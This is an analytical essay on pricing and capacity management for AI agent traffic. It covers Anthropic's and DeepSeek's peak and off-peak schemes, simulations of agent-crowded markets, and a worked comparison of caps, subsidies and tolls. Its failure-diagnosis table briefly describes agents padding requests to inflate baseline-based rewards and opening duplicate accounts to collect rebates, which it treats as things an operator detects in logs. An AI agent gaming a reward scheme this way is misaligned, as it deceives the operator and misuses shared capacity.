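Within two weeks, Anthropic announced a subsidy and then a toll, both in usage allowance instead of money. The subsidy ran from March 13 to 28, 2026. It doubled most subscribers' five-hour allowance outside weekday peak hours, and the extra use didn't count towards their weekly limits (Anthropic, *Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). In the promotion's last week, Anthropic announced a toll under which users would exhaust their five-hour allowance faster during peak hours (The AI Economy, *Anthropic's Demand Problem Is a Good Problem*, 2026).

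The restriction on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ended on May 6, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). By then Anthropic had agreed to rent a data centre with more than 220,000 GPUs, according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Neither of Anthropic's announcements gives figures on how much load moved, so the episode doesn't show whether the reward or the restriction worked better. Either could influence only subscribers likely to reach their limits. Following the bonus with a restriction makes sense for a provider running out of capacity, because a bonus increases total use and a restriction reduces it.

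| Instrument | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Limits per minute | Anthropic | Quota |
| Fast or priority service at a higher price | OpenAI, Google | Toll |
| Slow service at half price | OpenAI, Google | Subsidy |
| Off-peak discount, 2025 | PYMNTS on DeepSeek | Subsidy |
| Peak price, 2026 | DeepSeek | Toll |
| Double allowance in quiet hours | Anthropic | Subsidy |
| Allowance that runs out faster in busy hours | The AI Economy on Anthropic | Toll |
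| Capacity reserved for months ahead | Anthropic's Priority Tier | Quota bought in advance |

Anthropic no longer sells the last of these, according to its *Service tiers*. The table omits ordinary per-token charges because they discourage use in general without moving it away from busy hours or crowded tiers.

### Prices that never reach the agent

In all these services, the provider usually publishes prices on a web page, and a developer picks a tier with a setting in the code. The choice may never appear in the language model's input. In that case, the developer's sensitivity to price matters rather than the model's, and traffic may respond to a price change only when someone revises the code.

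Resellers can remove the price signal. When DeepSeek introduced its peak price, the reseller APIYI announced in *DeepSeek is switching to peak/off-peak billing* (2026) that it would charge its customers the peak rate at all hours, so they save nothing by waiting until night.

Agents can also miss a discount because accounting software records the wrong price. Companies use the LiteLLM gateway to route requests and track spending. LiteLLM's *Off-Peak Pricing* explains that someone must enter a provider's cheap hours for the tracked spending to match the invoice. Its example uses 16:30 to 00:30 UTC, the hours of DeepSeek's 2025 discount. A company that copied it today would record the full price for many hours that are now cheap, and an agent with a budget based on those records would have no incentive to use those hours.

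Free credit has a similar effect. DeepSeek deducts charges from a customer's granted balance before using money the customer paid in. A customer who doesn't expect to use up the granted balance has little reason to avoid the peak.

### When every customer has an agent

In *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* (Strange Loop Canon, March 2026), Alex Imas and Rohit Krishnan simulated a marketplace without prices, where customers look for contractors to do jobs such as assembling furniture or repairing a historic staircase. Each customer has hidden preferences over six attributes, and a match forms when both sides value it enough. As more customers get agents that contact contractors for them, the contractors' inboxes fill up. When every customer has an agent, requests rise fivefold, the response rate falls from 48% to 2%, and net welfare falls by 88%.

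A fivefold increase in requests would by itself lower the response rate only to about 10%. At 2%, the contractors answer about a fifth as many requests in total as before. The simulated contractors must therefore get much less done when overloaded, and the size of the loss depends on that assumption.

Imas and Krishnan then added prices, which let agents show how strongly they wanted a match and recovered most of the lost welfare. They didn't compare tolls with subsidies. A subsidy would be hard to design here because an agent could claim a reward for any number of messages it didn't send.

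Real traffic has also been used to set prices for language models, though for a different purpose. Guo, Bai and Jin (2025), in *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game*, look for the price that earns a provider the most. In their model, the cost to a user of sending a token to a provider is

price + w₁ × (load/capacity) + w₂ × (network delay) − b,

where b is the value that users see in that provider's model. Guo and colleagues estimated w₁, w₂ and each provider's b from OpenRouter's records, and the model explained about 90% of the variation in traffic.

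This is close to the cost formula behind tolls and subsidies, so the fit is encouraging. But the formula gives all users the same weights, so it can't show how much the weights vary between users. The separate b for each provider also makes a good fit easier. An operator could fit the same formula to each account in its own logs, then choose prices that minimise delay rather than maximise profit.

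### A procedure for the operator

1. Decide whether a quota is enough. A cap on the crowded resource needs no estimate of sensitivity and works immediately. It is the simpler choice if all requests matter about equally, or if the operator can see which ones are urgent. Long reservations are riskier, because customers may misjudge their needs. Brokers told The Information that some AI startups seem to have rented more servers than they can use.
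2. Follow one charge from the meter to whoever chooses the resource. If the charge disappears on the way, repair that link before setting any price. If the agent itself makes the choice, show it the price and its remaining budget.
3. Measure the lowest and highest sensitivity with the protocol described earlier, and count the agents that ignore prices. Existing logs can provide a first estimate. Suppose a request costs $0.20 at the standard price and $0.10 on a slower tier that takes five minutes longer. A customer who knowingly chooses the slower tier has a sensitivity of at least 50 minutes per dollar.
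4. Choose the instrument. A subsidy is suitable if the spread is close to 1 or the operator can make only small payments (for linear delays, the two guarantees cross at β = 1/S_U). A toll is safer if the spread is wide and larger charges are possible. If agents can't afford the toll or might leave because of it, the operator should add a lump-sum rebate for each billing account.
5. Set the size. A good first toll is the marginal-cost toll multiplied by 1/√(S_L·S_U). A good first subsidy is the resource's idle delay divided by S_L + S_U.
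6. Test the scheme on a fraction of the traffic that has its own fraction of the capacity.
7. Adjust the payment at announced intervals and leave it alone in between.

The operator's authority limits what it can do at each step. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: systems that one organisation governs, shared environments with agreed rules, and open networks with no central authority. A company can impose a toll on its own agents immediately, but a toll on a pool that several companies share may need their agreement first. On an open network, an operator can set terms only for its own resource.

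Raising a charge on agents that don't yet respond to it only takes money from them. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated agents whose dealings sometimes harmed others. When the agents had to bear the full expected harm, their total welfare fell from +262 to −67, but the average harmfulness of their dealings stayed the same. The agents followed scripts that didn't adapt to the charge, so it could change only their payoffs. On a shared resource, a charge on agents like these would bring the operator revenue but wouldn't reduce crowding.

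### One pool under five schemes

Suppose a pool receives 600 requests a minute, 200 from interactive agents with a person waiting for the answer and 400 from batch agents. Each request in the fast lane waits 2 + 0.02x seconds, where x is the number of requests the lane handles per minute. Each request in the slow queue waits 12 seconds at any load. The operator can't tell interactive requests from batch requests.

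Without a scheme, requests fill the fast lane until it is as slow as the queue, at x = 500 requests. Everyone then waits 12 seconds. The lowest possible average wait is 9.92 seconds, with 250 requests in the fast lane.

The operator has measured sensitivities from 0.5 to 8 seconds per credit, as in the earlier measurement example. Batch agents are probably more sensitive than interactive ones, but the operator can't rely on this because prompts and contracts also affect sensitivity. The comparison therefore includes one population in which every agent has s = 0.5, one in which every agent has s = 8, and a mixed one in which interactive agents have s = 0.5 and batch agents have s = 8.

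The operator considers a cap and three kinds of payment:

- **Cap.** The fast lane accepts 250 requests a minute, chosen without regard to urgency, and the rest go straight to the slow queue.
- **Subsidy.** Each request in the slow queue earns 10/(0.5 + 8), or about 1.18 credits. The 10 is the difference between the two idle delays.
- **Toll.** Each request in the fast lane pays half a credit for every second of delay it causes others, which is 0.01x credits.
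- **Steep toll with a rebate.** Requests pay 0.1x credits in the fast lane and 20 in the slow queue, and every request gets 20 back. The slow queue is then free, and the fast lane costs 0.1x − 20. The operator shares any remaining revenue equally among billing accounts.

The first table gives average waits in seconds.

| Scheme | All s = 0.5 | Mixed | All s = 8 | Interactive requests in the mixed population |
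|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.00 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| Cap | 9.92 | 9.92 | 9.92 | 9.92 |
| Subsidy | 11.54 | 10.00 | 11.54 | 6.00 |
| Toll | 10.67 | 10.00 | 10.67 | 6.00 |
| Steep toll with a rebate | 9.96 | 9.98 | 9.98 | 6.15 |

The second gives the operator's balance in credits per minute.

| Scheme | All s = 0.5 | Mixed | All s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or cap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subsidy | −152 | −471 | −671 |
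| Toll | +1,600 | +400 | +100 |
| Steep toll, before sharing the remaining revenue | +2,449 | +152 | +152 |
| Steep toll, after sharing it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The subsidy leaves 471 requests in the fast lane if all agents have s = 0.5 and only 29 if all have s = 8. In the second case the operator pays 671 credits a minute and saves 277 seconds of waiting. The simple toll keeps the load between 100 and 400, and the steep toll keeps it between 207 and 286.

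A steep toll can still burden individual vendors. If all agents have s = 0.5, a request in the fast lane costs 8.6 credits and saves 4.3 seconds. If the operator returns the revenue in equal shares, vendors get their money back on average, but a vendor with many urgent requests pays more than it gets back. When fewer than 200 requests use the fast lane, the formula gives a negative charge. The operator should then charge nothing, to avoid paying for needless requests.

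If the operator cares only about total delay, the cap is the best choice because it reaches the minimum in all three populations without payments. Payments are useful for deciding who gets the places in the fast lane. In the mixed population, the cap gives most of them to batch agents because they send most of the requests. The payments let nearly all the interactive requests into the fast lane and cut their wait from 9.92 to about 6 seconds.

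Combining the cap with a small subsidy of 0.65 credits is a reasonable compromise. The average wait is 9.92 seconds in all three populations, interactive requests in the mixed one wait 6.8 seconds, and the subsidy costs at most 234 credits a minute. A toll of 0.65 in the fast lane would produce the same choices and raise money. But if the batch agents have s = 2, the subsidy and the toll are both too small to keep them out of the fast lane, and which requests get in again depends on luck. The steep toll still works in this case, filling the fast lane with all 200 interactive requests and only 27 from batch agents.

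### Testing on part of the pool

Testing the toll by charging a random tenth of the agents and comparing them with the rest would fail in this pool. The charged agents, which send 60 requests a minute, would move to the slow queue. The fast lane would briefly speed up, so uncharged agents would take their places and its load would return to 500. Everyone would still wait 12 seconds. The operator would conclude that the toll does nothing, although charging everyone would cut the average wait by at least 1.3 seconds in each of the three populations.

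The same test also makes the agents look more sensitive to tolls than they are, because when both lanes are equally slow, even a tiny toll moves every agent that notices it.

The operator can avoid both errors by giving the test group a separate tenth of the fast lane. The delay in that lane is then 2 + 0.2x for a tenth of the requests. If the toll is scaled to match, the average waits should be the same as for the whole pool.

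If the pool can't be divided, the operator can charge everyone the toll on randomly chosen days and turn it off on the others. Switching every hour would exaggerate the benefit, because batch agents could postpone their work to the free hours and make those more crowded. If the average wait normally varies by about one second from day to day, the operator needs about nine days with the toll and nine without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.3-second improvement.

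Frequent changes to a running scheme make it hard for vendors to plan. OpenAI removed a five-hour usage cap in the summer of 2026 and restored it in late August. The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026) collected user comments in which the recurring complaint was the unpredictability of limits rather than their existence. DeepSeek announced its peak price three days before it took effect, which left vendors little time to reschedule their jobs. An operator can publish its toll formula and the date of the next review so that vendors know what might change.

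### Failures and how to find them in the logs

To diagnose a failure, the operator needs to log the billing account, the task, the resource, the price on offer and the price the agent received, along with the amount charged. It should also log which tier actually served the request, which Anthropic's and Google's API responses already include.

| Failure | Evidence in the logs | Other explanations to rule out |
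|---|---|---|
| Padded requests | Repeated requests whose results no later step uses, which stop when the baseline period ends | Scheduled tests or cache refreshes |
| Duplicate identities | New accounts soon after the operator announces a rebate, with the same payment details or prompts and little real use | Separate teams at one company |
| Agents that ignore the price | The price appears in the agent's input, but its choices are the same at every price | Prices that varied too little |
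| Whole groups switching at once | Load swings from one resource to the other right after price updates | An outage or a shared deadline |
| Tasks abandoned to avoid charges | More unfinished tasks when the toll rises, and requests that leave one resource without appearing at another | Tasks that weren't worth their cost |
| Bills passed to a user who never sees them | Charges rise, but the account's timing and choice of tier stay the same, often behind a gateway or reseller | Work that is too urgent to move |

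An operator that uses a plain toll can skip the checks for padding and duplicate identities. Agents can pad only if the scheme calculates rewards from a baseline, and they can profit from duplicate identities only if the scheme gives something to each identity.

Agents that ignore a price and agents that never receive one produce almost the same traffic. To tell them apart, the operator can put the price directly into the agents' input for a few days. If their choices change, the price wasn't reaching them before. If their choices stay the same, a cap would work better than a higher toll. An organisation that doesn't watch its bill can also lose access suddenly. When it reaches Anthropic's monthly spending cap, its requests fail with an error code for that cap, and retrying doesn't help until access resumes. An account that keeps retrying after this error probably has nobody monitoring its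 costs.

To detect group switching, the operator can compare the swings in the fast lane's load with those expected by chance. If each of the 600 requests independently chose the fast lane with a probability of 250/600, the lane would receive between about 226 and 274 requests in 95% of minutes. Swings between 50 and 450 would mean that many agents were reacting to the same signal. Updating the price at different moments for different accounts should break up such groups without changing the average price.

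Abandoned tasks are harder to judge, because a toll is supposed to discourage requests that aren't worth the delay they cause. In the example, the toll should move requests from the fast lane to the slow queue and leave the total at 600. If the fast lane loses 250 requests and the queue gains only 200, the other 50 have disappeared. The operator then has to sample the unfinished tasks and ask the vendors whether anyone still needed the results.
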